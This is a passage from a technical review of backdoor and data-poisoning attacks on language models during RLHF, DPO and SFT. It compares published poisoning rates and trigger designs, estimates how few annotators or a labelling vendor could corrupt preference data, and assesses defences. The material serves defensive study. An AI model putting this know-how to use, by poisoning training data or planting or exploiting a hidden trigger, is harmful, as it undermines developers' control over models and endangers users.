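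| SFT data | Reward model's preference pairs | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of refusals poisoned | Clean | Near-zero success in all models |
| Clean | 5% poisoned | Near-zero success |
| 2% of refusals poisoned | 5% poisoned | High success in the larger models, none in Qwen3 1.7B |

A reward model that had little effect on a clean policy preserved the backdoor in a policy that already answered triggered requests harmfully. This is the best evidence that the policy's starting behaviour matters. In Llama-3 8B, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals, about 23 examples, was enough to produce a clear effect.

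One of their charts is captioned as Qwen3 1.7B but most likely shows one of the larger models. It plots attack success under PPO for different mixtures of SFT and reward-model poison, and the combined attack largely succeeds. According to the text and another plot, however, Qwen3 1.7B resisted the combined attack entirely, even with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned. The main finding doesn't depend on this chart, because separate results for Llama-3 8B show the same pattern, with harmful answers to triggered prompts only when both stages were poisoned.

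Sanderson and colleagues set beta to 0.3. With that value and the same two-point gap, the toy formula gives results much like theirs when the SFT data contains poison. A policy that starts out harmful on 90% of triggered prompts ends up harmful on about 1% if a clean reward model favours the safe answer, and on nearly 100% if a poisoned one favours the harmful answer.

If the clean policy gives harmful answers to 0.1% of triggered prompts, the formula gives a rate of 44% after PPO, but the rate in the experiment was close to zero. If the real numbers were close to these, the KL penalty can't have stopped the attack, and PPO must have failed to find the harmful answers. If the clean policy started at 0.001%, though, the penalty alone would have kept the rate below 1%. Telling these explanations apart would require sampling many answers to triggered prompts from the SFT model before PPO begins.

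A further test used different triggers for the SFT poison and the preference poison, as if two attackers were working independently. With 1% of the refusals and 3% of the preference pairs poisoned, the reward model's trigger had almost no effect on Llama-3 8B after PPO, and the SFT trigger had none. For the attack to work, it seems the policy has to respond harmfully to the same trigger that the reward model rewards. However, the poisoning rates were lower than in the main test, which may partly explain the failure.

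In the other test, poisoned SFT was followed by a round of clean DPO, then by PPO with a poisoned reward model. The clean DPO largely suppressed the SFT backdoor, and PPO with the poisoned reward model did not restore it. Poison introduced in the DPO stage, however, persisted through PPO.

That result is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that clean preference training only deactivates an SFT backdoor. Their evidence is that the backdoor survives when the preference data is poisoned too. But nothing had deactivated the backdoor in those runs, since the poisoned reward model supported it from the start of PPO. The run with clean DPO in the middle is closer to a real test of reactivation, and there the backdoor stayed suppressed.

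Rarity can't explain the Qwen3 1.7B result either. If the model's SFT backdoor was as strong as the reported 90%, it wrote many harmful answers at the start of PPO, yet the poisoned reward model didn't preserve them. Perhaps a small reward model is less reliable than a large one at learning to respond to an ordinary sentence. Sanderson and colleagues call this pattern a capacity threshold, but the term doesn't explain why it occurs.

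### The same poison under DPO

Sanderson and colleagues also measured how the two kinds of poison combine when DPO replaces PPO. The table shows their results for Qwen3 1.7B. The number of examples in each row follows from the sizes of the two datasets, about 4,500 refusals and 42,500 preference pairs.

| Refusals poisoned in SFT | Preference pairs poisoned in DPO | Poisoned examples in total (approx.) | Attack success rate |
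|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 640 | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 850 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 450 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 300 | 60.8% |

Flipping preference labels was enough to plant the backdoor with DPO, but not with PPO. Poisoning a small amount of the SFT data as well reduced the number of flipped labels needed with DPO.

The paper compares the strategies by adding the two percentages, so it treats poisoning 0.5% of one dataset and 1% of the other as equal to poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone. But the datasets are very different sizes. The split attack used about 450 poisoned examples, while the attack on DPO alone used about 640, so splitting the poison worked even better than the paper claims. The paper also describes the combination of 2% and 0.5% as a larger budget that achieved less, but that combination used about 300 examples, the fewest of any attack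 in the table that worked at all.

These results are further evidence that tolerance of noisy labels does not explain why RLHF resists poisoning. The labels from Anthropic's annotators are equally noisy for PPO and DPO, yet DPO picked up the backdoor with 2% of the pairs poisoned. The policy's protection under PPO must therefore come from something PPO does differently.

The comparison between DPO and PPO isn't fully controlled. Sanderson and colleagues updated all of the model's parameters in DPO but only a small set of added weights in PPO, and they raised PPO's learning rate to compensate.

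### A success at a 1% poisoning rate

Dutta and colleagues report PPO results that seem to contradict all this. With 1% of the preference pairs poisoned, the SUDO trigger had an attack success rate of 62.5% in Gemma-2B and 62.3% in Llama-3.2-3B. Rando and Tramèr needed a poisoning rate five times as high, in larger models.

The figures should be compared with a baseline, because these policies often answered harmfully even without the trigger. On a set of 200 supposedly normal prompts, the poisoned Gemma-2B gave 22.7% harmful answers, or about 45. Of those prompts, 50 were violent requests without a trigger and 150 were harmless requests, some with a trigger. Even if the model answered a tenth of the harmless requests harmfully, it must also have answered about 61% of the violent requests harmfully without a trigger, nearly the same rate as with SUDO.

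Another test gives a higher estimate of SUDO's effect. When the researchers replaced SUDO with angry sentences that the model had never seen in training, it still answered 42.0% of violent requests harmfully, so by this comparison SUDO itself added about 20 percentage points. Raising the poisoning rate tenfold, to 10%, increased the success rate only to 70.1%, which also suggests that much of the 62.5% had little to do with the poison.

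If the policies already answered violent requests that readily, the result supports the explanation based on rare answers, because the poisoned reward model would have had many harmful replies to reward from the start of PPO.

Dutta and colleagues also concentrated the poison by putting it only into violent prompts, of which they found 8,578 in Anthropic's harmlessness data. Poisoning 1% of the whole set, about 425 pairs, therefore meant poisoning roughly 5% of the violent ones. Rando and Tramèr likewise found that an attack confined to one subject needed less poison than a universal one.

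The three studies also differ in how they prepared the policy and what they counted as success:

| | Rando and Tramèr | Sanderson and colleagues | Dutta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean part of the SFT data | Chosen answers from Anthropic's preference pairs | 4,500 refusals and 20,000 general instructions | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data |
| Poison in the SFT data | Yes, in the runs with published figures | Varied | Apparently yes |
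| Poisoned prompts | Any from the harmlessness data | Any from the harmlessness data | Violent prompts only |
| Measure of success | Average score from a clean reward model | Share of compliant answers, judged by hand | Share of harmful answers, judged by GPT-4.1 |
| Result under PPO | Backdoor at 5% | Near zero at 5% unless SFT is also poisoned | About 62% at 1% |

The entry "apparently yes" is based on Dutta and colleagues' overview of the method, which uses the poisoned pairs in SFT as well as DPO. If they prepared their PPO models the same way, SFT had trained those models on harmful answers to triggered requests before PPO began.

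Disagreement between the judges is unlikely to explain the results. GPT-4.1's judgments matched a human annotator's on 98.5% of 200 answers. Sanderson and colleagues also counted a bare offer to help with a harmful request as compliance, so they weren't missing weak successes.

### What counts as clean SFT data

Rando and Tramèr say their attack also works with clean SFT data, which is harder to reconcile with the near-zero result from Sanderson and colleagues. Rando and Tramèr did not report their clean-data runs, and the backdoor in those runs may have been weaker or needed more flipped labels.

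The choice of SFT data may also affect whether the backdoor reaches the policy. The clean SFT data in the SUDO study consisted of answers that honest annotators had chosen from Anthropic's pairs. The annotators chose the less harmful of two answers, which may not be a refusal. In one chosen answer to a question about ambushing Joe Biden, the assistant says it has no idea and asks how it could be done. Sanderson and colleagues instead trained their models on thousands of explicit refusals of direct requests. A policy trained to imitate Anthropic's chosen answers probably produces harmful answers more often, and PPO can reward each one.

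If this explanation is right, teaching a model to refuse firmly before PPO also makes it harder to backdoor through the reward model. Researchers could test this by using the same poisoned reward model to train several clean policies that differ only in how often they comply with harmful requests at the start. No published experiment has done this.

### Ranking an answer first and writing it

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* tested DPO, which uses no reward model, and still found a gap between preference and behaviour. The attacker tried to make two public models with clean SFT hostile to AI, and the table gives the full results.

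| | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs ranked as the attacker intended, before DPO | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| The same, after DPO | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Attack success rate on new prompts, before DPO | 1% | 1% |
| Attack success rate on new prompts, after DPO | 30% | 7% |

The researchers suggest that the gap arises because DPO teaches a model which of two answers is more probable, while SFT directly raises the probability of the answer the model is trained to imitate. In their main experiments, which used SFT on other tasks, the attacks succeeded on at least 82% of new triggered prompts.

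DPO can make a model rank the attacker's answer above the honest one without making it likely to write that answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker's answer has a log-probability of −210 before training and the honest one −200. (These are natural logarithms, used because the probability of a long answer is tiny.) After DPO, the attacker's answer has −205 and the honest one −225. The model now ranks the attacker's answer 20 points higher, but at −205 it will still practically never write that exact answer. Whether it writes something similar depends on how the training changed the probabilities of all its other possible answers, which comparing these two doesn't measure.

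The BenchDoor test ran each model only once. Sanderson and colleagues had much greater success with DPO, but they used a fixed sentence as the trigger and counted any compliance with a harmful request as a success. The BenchDoor attack had to make the model recognise a whole subject and produce an unrequested opinion. How far a learned preference changes behaviour depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do, even when training acts directly on the policy.

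## How many corrupted labels are needed and who could supply them

Published papers report successful attacks with 0.3% to 5% of the preference pairs poisoned. The table lists the main results in order of poisoning rate.

| Study | Training | Attacker's power | Goal | Poisoning rate | Share of what | Poisoned pairs (approx.) | Success measured in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Reward model only | Flips labels, sees all the data | Promote one answer | 0.3% | 30,000 harmlessness pairs | 90 | Reward model |
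| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model only | Writes prompts and ranks | Universal jailbreak | 0.5% | 42,537 harmlessness pairs | 212 | Reward model |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | Adds triggers and flips labels, sees all the data | Universal jailbreak | 0.5% | 42,537 harmlessness pairs | 212 | Policy |
| Dutta and colleagues | PPO | Writes prompts and ranks | Jailbreak on violent requests | 1% | About 42,500 harmlessness pairs | 425 | Policy |
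| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Best-of-N | Adds finished pairs, also poisons SFT | Mentions of a target | 1% | About 352,000 mixed pairs | 3,500 | Policy |
| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO | Writes prompts and ranks | Universal jailbreak | 1.5% | About 42,500 harmlessness pairs | 640 | Policy |
| Rando and Tramèr | PPO | Writes prompts and ranks | Jailbreak on one subject | 3% | 42,537 harmlessness pairs | 1,276 | Policy |
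| Wang and colleagues | PPO | Flips labels, sees all the data | Longer answers | 3% | About 330,000 harmlessness pairs | 9,900 | Policy |
| Fu and colleagues | DPO | Rewrites answers | Mentions of a name | 3% | About 160,000 mixed pairs | 4,800 | Policy |
| Fu and colleagues | DPO | Adds triggers and flips labels, sees all the data | Less helpful answers | 5% | About 62,000 mixed pairs | 3,098 | Policy |
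| Rando and Tramèr | PPO | Writes prompts and ranks | Universal jailbreak | 5% | 42,537 harmlessness pairs | 2,127 | Policy |

Only some of these rates are thresholds. The universal backdoor failed under PPO at 4%, and the attack by Wang and colleagues failed at 1%, so their rows show roughly where each attack began to work. The rates from Baumgärtner and colleagues and Fu and colleagues are the ones they chose for their main tests. The 1% result from Dutta and colleagues needs careful interpretation because their policies also answered many violent requests without the trigger.

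### Why the figures differ so much

Six of the rows use Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, so dataset size can't explain the tenfold range among them. Much of that range depends on whether the researchers tested the reward model or the policy, how broad the attacker's goal was and, under DPO, whether the attacker chose which labels to flip or flipped them at random.

The 0.3% result came from a setup that favored the attack in nearly every way, including a dataset full of near-identical answers. No attack in the table planted a universal jailbreak through PPO at a poisoning rate anywhere near that low.

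Wang and colleagues' attack needed a smaller percentage of flipped labels than the universal backdoor, but more than four times as many flipped labels in total. The percentage also depends on which data a developer combines for training. Bai and colleagues collected about 162,000 comparisons across helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained reward models on mixtures of the two. The 2,127 flips that make up 5% of the harmlessness pairs would be only 1.3% of a dataset that size.

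### Rate or count

Whether those 2,127 flips would still work in the larger dataset depends on whether the attack requires a certain share of poisoned pairs or a certain number. If it requires a certain share, a developer can dilute the poison by collecting more honest data, but otherwise more data offers little protection.

In an extra SUDO run, two passes of PPO at a 3% poisoning rate gave a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%. Rando and Tramèr took this as a sign that the rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen in training. But the second pass repeated the same prompts. The 3% run had 1,276 distinct flipped pairs and the 5% run had 2,127, so the number of distinct pairs could explain the result just as well. The dataset never changed size, so the rate and the number of distinct pairs always rose together.

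The evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters, rather than their share of the data, comes from stages of training other than RLHF. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for larger models, as is usual. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in this text, each with a trigger immediately followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 none did. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, and this 22-fold difference had almost no effect on the result.

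Souly and colleagues then ran a test closer to the present subject. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but to comply when a trigger of three Latin-sounding words followed the request. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They summarised the results with a fitted curve:

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

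Here $n$ is the dataset size and $k$ is the number of poisoned examples. For an 80% success rate, the curve gives a $k$ of about 30 when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000. The curve only describes the range the researchers tested, and they warn that other formulas could fit equally well.

In a similar test on GPT-3.5-turbo, the trigger made the model answer in German. The attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

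The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the model is trained. In the smallest GPT-3.5-turbo dataset, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers lowered the learning rate, the size of each training step, by a factor of 16. The order of the data mattered too. When the Llama model was trained on all the poisoned examples first, enough clean training afterwards removed the backdoor almost entirely.

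### When honest data dilutes the poison

All of these fine-tuning tests used SFT. For preference data, the answer probably depends on whether honest labels contradict the attacker's.

Take an attack without a trigger, such as one that rewards longer answers. Suppose that many pairs differ only in length, and that a share $q$ of their labels favours the longer answer. The reward model fits those labels best when the longer answer's lead, $\Delta$, satisfies

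$$\sigma(\Delta) = q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The formula depends only on $q$, the share of labels that are corrupted. If the developer doubles the honest data and the attacker adds no more labels, $q$ falls and the attack weakens.

With a rare trigger such as SUDO, no honest label contradicts the attacker's, so $q$ equals one however large the rest of the dataset is. The reward model then fits the labels best by scoring the harmful answer higher without limit, and only the amount of training on SUDO prompts restricts the gap. In a single pass over the data, the model trains on each of 212 poisoned pairs once, whether the dataset contains 42,000 other pairs or a million.

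Honest pairs may still interfere with the backdoor, because they teach the reward model to prefer safe answers in general, and it has to learn SUDO as an exception. Souly and colleagues added only harmless questions as clean data in their jailbreak experiment, so they didn't fully test this. They kept the number of refused harmful requests equal to the number of poisoned ones, whereas a growing harmlessness dataset would contain more and more examples of the safe behaviour the attacker wants to reverse. Their German test is closer to this case, since every added clean example showed the model answering in English, and the number of poisoned examples needed still stayed about the same.

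The poisoning rate may also matter during PPO. Suppose a developer collects a million preference pairs, 2,127 of which contain the trigger, and then runs PPO on 100,000 of the prompts. The policy will see only about 213 triggered prompts, a tenth of the number it saw in the SUDO experiment at a 5% poisoning rate. The reward model could be as corrupt as before, but the policy would have far fewer chances to generate a harmful answer. This dilution doesn't happen under DPO, which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs.

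A direct test would hold the number of poisoned preference pairs fixed and vary the number of clean ones, which none of the studies in the table did. Souly and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that the earlier post-training studies they reviewed, including the SUDO study and Fu and colleagues' benchmark, had not examined how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. That is slightly too strong, because both studies varied the poisoning rate. However, they did so by changing the number of poisoned pairs.

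Comparing different datasets can't replace that test. Kusaka and colleagues used Wang and colleagues' length attack to flip 5% of the labels in two datasets, about 3,700 in one and 8,000 in the other. With DPO, Llama-2-7B's answers became 29% longer on the smaller dataset and 108% longer on the larger. For Phi-3.5-mini, the figures were 44% and 55%. The larger number of flips may have contributed to the larger increases, but the datasets also contain different prompts and answers.

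### A lower bound on the number of flips

Three theoretical papers calculate how many corrupted labels or pairs an attacker would need. Yang and colleagues study label flips under a simple form of DPO, in which fixed features describe each answer and the policy learns only their weights. They assume that the attacker is aiming for a particular policy and that some set of flips can produce it.

At the target policy, the honest data pulls training back towards the clean policy. Let $g^\dagger$ be that pull, the gradient of the clean loss at the target. The flips have to cancel it. Flipping one label shifts the gradient by $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' features. Since each answer's list of features has a length of at most one, the shift has a length of at most $2\beta$. The number of flips, $K$, must therefore satisfy

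$$K \;\ge\; \frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}$$

An attacker needs at least enough corrupted labels to offset a known opposing influence on the reward model, given a limit on how much each label can contribute. That number may still not be enough, because labels that push the model in different directions partly cancel out.

Yang and colleagues quantify that waste with a second result. Suppose the attacker needs a total push 100 times as strong as the strongest single flip. If all the flips push in exactly the same direction, 100 could be enough, but if they all push at right angles to one another, the attacker needs at least 10,000. If the similarity between any two directions is at most 0.1 (where 1 means parallel), the minimum is about 312. The number of flips needed therefore depends heavily on whether the dataset contains many pairs that differ in the same way.

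The first bound also helps explain when the rate of corrupted labels matters and when the count does. The pull $g^\dagger$ is a sum over all the clean pairs. Suppose the target contradicts honest annotators' preferences on every prompt, and each clean pair adds an average net pull of $0.02\beta$. With $N$ pairs the bound is then $0.01N$, or 1% of the data at any size. But if the target differs from the clean policy only on prompts containing a rare trigger, pairs without the trigger add nothing to the sum, and the bound no longer grows with the dataset. This holds only if the trigger has features of its own, which it may not have in a real model.

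Yang and colleagues note that a smaller beta weakens each flipped label, so an attacker may need more of them to overcome a fixed opposing influence. However, beta also scales the influence of the clean pairs, so much of the effect cancels. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2, a lower beta made the backdoor stronger.

Their tests on real preference data don't show the minimum number of corrupted labels an attack needs either. The researchers first picked a set of labels to flip, seven out of 50 (14%) or ten out of 401 (2.5%), and defined the target as whatever those flips would produce. They then checked whether their algorithms could recover the set. This shows that the search methods work, but the researchers chose the rates in advance.

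A later paper from the same group, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, bounds how far an attack can move a policy trained with a defence. Part of that bound is proportional to the poisoning rate, $K/N$, but a low rate guarantees little against a rare trigger, even in a large dataset. This is because the bound on the policy's parameters also divides by a measure of how tightly the data constrains the least-constrained feature. If only a few pairs contain the trigger, the data barely constrains the trigger's features, so this divisor shrinks along with the poisoning rate.

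### The cheapest set of flips

Kusaka and colleagues also prove bounds on how far their method can cut the number of flips in an existing attack. The bounds assume that the developer finds the reward model that fits the data perfectly, and then the best policy for it. They also assume that the attacker can change the probability of a label by any fraction, whereas a real annotator either flips it or doesn't.

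As the theory predicts, the method removed a larger share of the flips on language models when there were more preference pairs per feature. On 73,907 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, it removed 13.4% of the flips for Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3,072 features, and 8.2% for Llama-2-13B, which has 5,120. On Anthropic's 160,800 pairs, it removed 30.4% and 20.0%, respectively. It removed none on a third dataset, which had only 3,820 pairs, about as many as the models had features.

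Richer features should therefore make a model somewhat harder to attack with only a few corrupted labels, if training doesn't change those features. Full training does change them, and for that case the paper proves only a bound that is more pessimistic for the developer, which the researchers consider too conservative in practice. None of these bounds gives a minimum poisoning rate for backdoors in general, because each calculation starts from a specific attack.

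### Adding pairs to RLHF and DPO

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker more freedom. The attacker knows the clean data and the training method, and adds new preference pairs instead of flipping labels. The paper also assumes that, for any difference in features, the attacker can find two answers that differ in exactly that way, though such answers may not exist in real text.

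For RLHF on single-turn conversations, one of their results gives a number of added pairs that is always sufficient:

$$\hat n \;\le\; \left\lceil \frac{\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2 + 2\bar n\,\|\omega^\dagger\|}{0.278} \right\rceil$$

Here $\bar n$ is the number of clean pairs, $\omega^\dagger$ is the vector of reward-model weights the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. If $\omega^\dagger$ has a norm of one and the penalty is negligible, the formula allows about 7.2 added pairs for every clean one. For the 42,537 harmlessness pairs, that is more than 300,000 added pairs, whereas flipping only 212 labels corrupted a real reward model.

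The bound grows in proportion to the clean dataset. It shows only that this many pairs are enough for an attacker, but Yang and colleagues cite it as showing that an attacker *needs* a number that grows in this way. Nika and colleagues prove only one lower bound for an existing dataset. It applies to DPO and falls by one for each clean pair, so for a large dataset it is negative and doesn't rule out any number of pairs.

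They also find that the further the target policy lies from the starting policy, the more pairs an attacker needs against DPO relative to RLHF, which would make DPO safer against attacks that aim for drastic changes. But in experiments, Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor through DPO with poisoning rates that had almost no effect under PPO.

The conflict probably has two causes. First, the comparison depends on the same lower bound, so it only applies if the clean dataset is small or the target is very distant. With 42,537 clean pairs and a penalty strength of one, the two policies' parameters would have to be at least 109 units apart, on a scale where an answer's features have a length of at most one. Second, the theory assumes that the second stage of RLHF finds the best policy for the poisoned reward model. PPO has to find that policy by trial and error, and the SUDO attack failed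 at this step at 4%.

To turn any of these bounds into a percentage for a real model, a researcher would need to know which parameter values produce a working backdoor and how strongly the honest data counteracts them. Large models also change their features as they learn, so neither quantity stays fixed during training. The theory is more useful for showing what reduces the number of corrupted labels an attack needs, such as a trigger that honest data never contradicts, or many pairs that differ in the same way.

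### What one annotator could contribute

In the experiments, 0.5% and 5% of the 42,537 preference pairs come to about 213 and 2,127 pairs. In a dataset of a million pairs, the same rates would be 5,000 and 50,000.

The number of people needed to supply the corrupted labels depends on how the work is divided. Bai and colleagues report that roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data in Anthropic's project, an average of 4% each. If the harmlessness pairs followed the same pattern, each of these workers supplied about 1,700 on average. One of them could have corrupted a reward model like Rando and Tramèr's by mislabelling 212 pairs, or about one in eight. Because a conversation usually yielded about four comparisons, this would have taken about 53 conversations.

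The next table extends the calculation to two other projects. It assumes that the workers in each row did equal amounts of labelling, although the actual amounts surely differed.

| Project | Workers | Average share each | Reaching 0.5% | Reaching 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant | About 20, for 80% of the data | 4% | One worker mislabels 1 pair in 8 | Two workers mislabel 5 in 8 |
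| InstructGPT | About 40 | 2.5% | One worker mislabels 1 pair in 5 | Two workers mislabel every pair |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70 | 1.4% | One worker mislabels about 1 pair in 3 | Four workers mislabel 7 in 8 |

In all three, a single annotator could corrupt 0.5% of the labels, and two to four working together could corrupt 5%. Rando and Tramèr thought 5% was likely impractical, but with a workforce this concentrated it looks possible, though difficult. Some workers label more than others, so one of Anthropic's top 20 may have supplied 5% alone.

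The attack is harder than the table suggests for several reasons. Anthropic's researchers evaluated the writing of their most prolific workers, so a heavy contributor attracted more attention. The 80% figure dates from when the researchers chose whom to keep, and the workforce changed afterwards. A SUDO-style attack also requires control of the prompts, which InstructGPT's annotators mostly lacked.

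An annotator also can't use the most efficient attacks, which require access to the whole dataset. For an annotator who writes prompts and flips labels but doesn't choose among other people's pairs, the closest figure is Sanderson and colleagues' 1.5%, or about 640 pairs. One of Anthropic's prolific workers could have supplied that many with less than 40% of their labels.

### Larger datasets, vendors and users

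The Anthropic figures date from 2022, and a commercial developer may now collect far more comparisons from far more people. Suppose 1,000 workers each label 1,000 pairs, for a million in total. Corrupting 0.5% of the labels would take five workers who mislabel every pair they see, and corrupting 5% would take 50. At an assumed two minutes per comparison, 5,000 labels would take about 167 hours and 50,000 would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly ten months of full-time work for one person.

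If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs rather than their share of the dataset, it needs far fewer workers. One of the 1,000 workers could supply 212 poisoned pairs in about seven hours, and three could supply 2,127. Whether a million-pair dataset is safe from a single annotator therefore depends largely on whether the number or the share matters, which the studies in the table didn't test.

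A labelling company is in a much stronger position than its workers to corrupt the data. If a vendor supplied a quarter of the million pairs, someone who controlled its records could corrupt 5% of all the labels by changing one in five of the vendor's. That person could also search all 250,000 pairs for the ones most useful to the attack, as Wang and colleagues' attacker does. This would take only one dishonest insider or one break-in, whereas 50 annotators would have to conspire to do the same. Souly and colleagues observe that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but add that researchers have studied how feasible this is less than they have studied planting text on the web.

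Ordinary users could also supply corrupted labels if developers train on their feedback. Rando and Tramèr warn that curating preference data may become harder if developers automatically use feedback from chat services with millions of untrusted users. These users write their own prompts, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, and see answers from the model under attack. Each user would normally supply a tiny share of the data, so an attacker who had to corrupt a fixed fraction of it would need a large coordinated group. A handful of persistent users might be enough if the attack took only a few hundred corrupted pairs, regardless of the dataset's size.

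## Whether real training is better protected than the experiments

Poisoning experiments leave out much of what a commercial developer does. The PPO tests used policies of at most 13 billion parameters. Only DPO tests used larger ones, up to 32 billion in Fu and colleagues' benchmark. Most studies used public preference sets that are several years old, ran one round of training and accepted every label unchecked. Rando and Tramèr call for tests on larger models with better data. If developers screen annotators or keep datasets separate, an attacker may need far more corrupted labels than the experiments suggest.

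The experiments tested fairly crude attackers. Most used one fixed trigger and couldn't adapt their prompts to the model under attack. Larger models were not reliably safer in the studies that compared sizes. Whether real training is safer therefore depends largely on developers' safeguards. Several have a clear rationale, but researchers have tested few against a backdoor.

### Screening the annotators

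Labelling platforms mix in questions with known answers and give each worker a trust score, according to Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, who studied preference poisoning in image generators. Such checks can expose a worker who flips labels indiscriminately. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A worker who flipped one label in eight would agree with colleagues about 67% of the time:

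$$\tfrac{7}{8}\times 72.6\% \;+\; \tfrac{1}{8}\times 27.4\% \;\approx\; 67\%$$

About 400 pairs labelled twice would separate those two rates fairly clearly, though a developer might blame carelessness.

An annotator planting a backdoor is less likely to be caught, because they flip labels only on prompts that contain the trigger. The platform's test questions don't contain the trigger, so the annotator's trust score stays high. Filters that look for suspicious labels during training did little better against Wang and colleagues' attack.

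### A second annotator

Rando and Tramèr suggested having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. SUDO was so effective because no honest label ever contradicted the trigger, and splitting the work this way would remove that condition.

Suppose a share $d$ of the workforce is dishonest. These workers add the trigger to their own prompts and reverse the ranking whenever they see it. If the developer assigns rankers at random, only a share $d$ of the triggered prompts gets a reversed label. If honest rankers make no mistakes, the harmful answer's best-fitting lead is again $\Delta = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, now with $q = d$. With 5% of workers dishonest, $\Delta$ is about −2.9, so the safe answer stays well ahead even when the trigger is present. The harmful answer takes the lead only if more than half the workforce is dishonest. Honest mistakes lower that threshold. If honest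 rankers choose the harmful answer 27% of the time, the attackers need about 32% of the workforce, still far more than the few workers who could have corrupted Anthropic's data when each person both wrote prompts and ranked answers. An honest ranker might also report a strange word that keeps turning up in prompts.

Rando and Tramèr didn't test this arrangement, so the case for it rests on reasoning like this. It also doesn't protect against triggers that occur naturally, such as the word "How", because a dishonest ranker can use them without anyone planting them.

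Duan and colleagues found another attack that can work even when annotators are honest, at least for images. The attacker submits a prompt with two pictures, and other people label them. One picture is attractive and looks normal, but tiny pixel changes make the reward model's image encoder represent it much like a picture containing the attacker's chosen content. The other picture is plainly worse, so honest annotators should prefer the attractive one, and the reward model learns to reward the hidden content. The attacker must know the encoder and be allowed to submit pictures, which a crowdworker who only ranks can't do. Text has no obvious equivalent of an invisible pixel change.

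### Separate sources for SFT and preference data

A developer can also get its SFT examples and its preference pairs from different suppliers. If an attacker corrupts only the SFT data, the reward model stays clean and gives the planted behaviour no special reward. With only the preference data corrupted, the policy rarely produces the behaviour for the reward model to reward.

Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend this safeguard but only simulated it, without training a new policy on the answers their clean reward model chose.

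The reward-model tests suggest that the protection varies with the data. On Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, clean reward models scored the poisoned answer above the originally chosen one in 22% of comparisons on average, against 88% for poisoned reward models. On a dataset of Reddit answers, the figures were 65% for clean models and 90% for poisoned ones. The clean figure was higher there perhaps because a language model had written the poisoned answers and Reddit users had written the originals. It is still well below the 82.8% that nearly all the successful attacks needed.

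Training runs provide better evidence. Sanderson and colleagues found that PPO produced a working backdoor only when they had poisoned both the SFT data and the preference data. Duan and colleagues saw part of the same pattern in an image generator. After they used SFT to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw Donald Trump when a prompt mentioned a joker, reinforcement learning with a clean reward model gradually weakened the association.

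Separate data sources protect much less under DPO, where poisoning 2% of the preference pairs was enough by itself to plant a backdoor. They also help only if different people control them, but one labelling company may supply both datasets. Sanderson and colleagues warn that a developer who tests each stage alone could judge the poison in each harmless, even though the two amounts are dangerous together.

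### Fresh prompts for reinforcement learning

The SUDO attack depended on PPO reusing the annotators' prompts. If a developer runs PPO on prompts from elsewhere, the trigger never appears, so PPO can't reward the policy for answering triggered prompts harmfully. OpenAI used only customers' prompts for InstructGPT's PPO stage, which would have kept out a trigger planted by annotators.

Rando and Tramèr never ran PPO on fresh prompts with a poisoned reward model, but the reasoning seems sound for a rare word such as SUDO if the SFT data is clean. It fails for common triggers such as "traffic accident" and "fruit", which Duan and colleagues used, because ordinary users type these phrases anyway. An attacker who is also a customer could put even a rare trigger into the new prompts.

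Fresh prompts don't help under DPO, and they may also fail if the developer keeps using the reward model after training. Some systems, as Baumgärtner and colleagues mention, generate several answers to a user's question and use the reward model to pick one. If the user types the trigger and one of the answers is harmful, a poisoned reward model can select it even though the policy never learned the backdoor.

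### Losses that tolerate flipped labels

Developers could instead change the training loss so that flipped labels do less damage. In October 2026, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* introduced two such methods for DPO. Both start by giving each preference pair an impact score,

$$s_i = \beta\,\big\|\psi(x_i,y_w)-\psi(x_i,y_l)\big\|$$

where $\psi$ lists an answer's features. The score measures how far a flip of that label would shift training. It is the same whichever answer carries the label "chosen", so an attacker can't alter it by flipping the label.

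The developer picks a number $K$, the most flips an attacker could have made. Trim-K discards the $K$ highest-scoring pairs, whether or not their labels were flipped, and trains on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the high-scoring ones less weight. The researchers also tested both methods with an added penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

For Trim-K, they prove that any set of up to $K$ flips can change the training gradient by only a limited amount:

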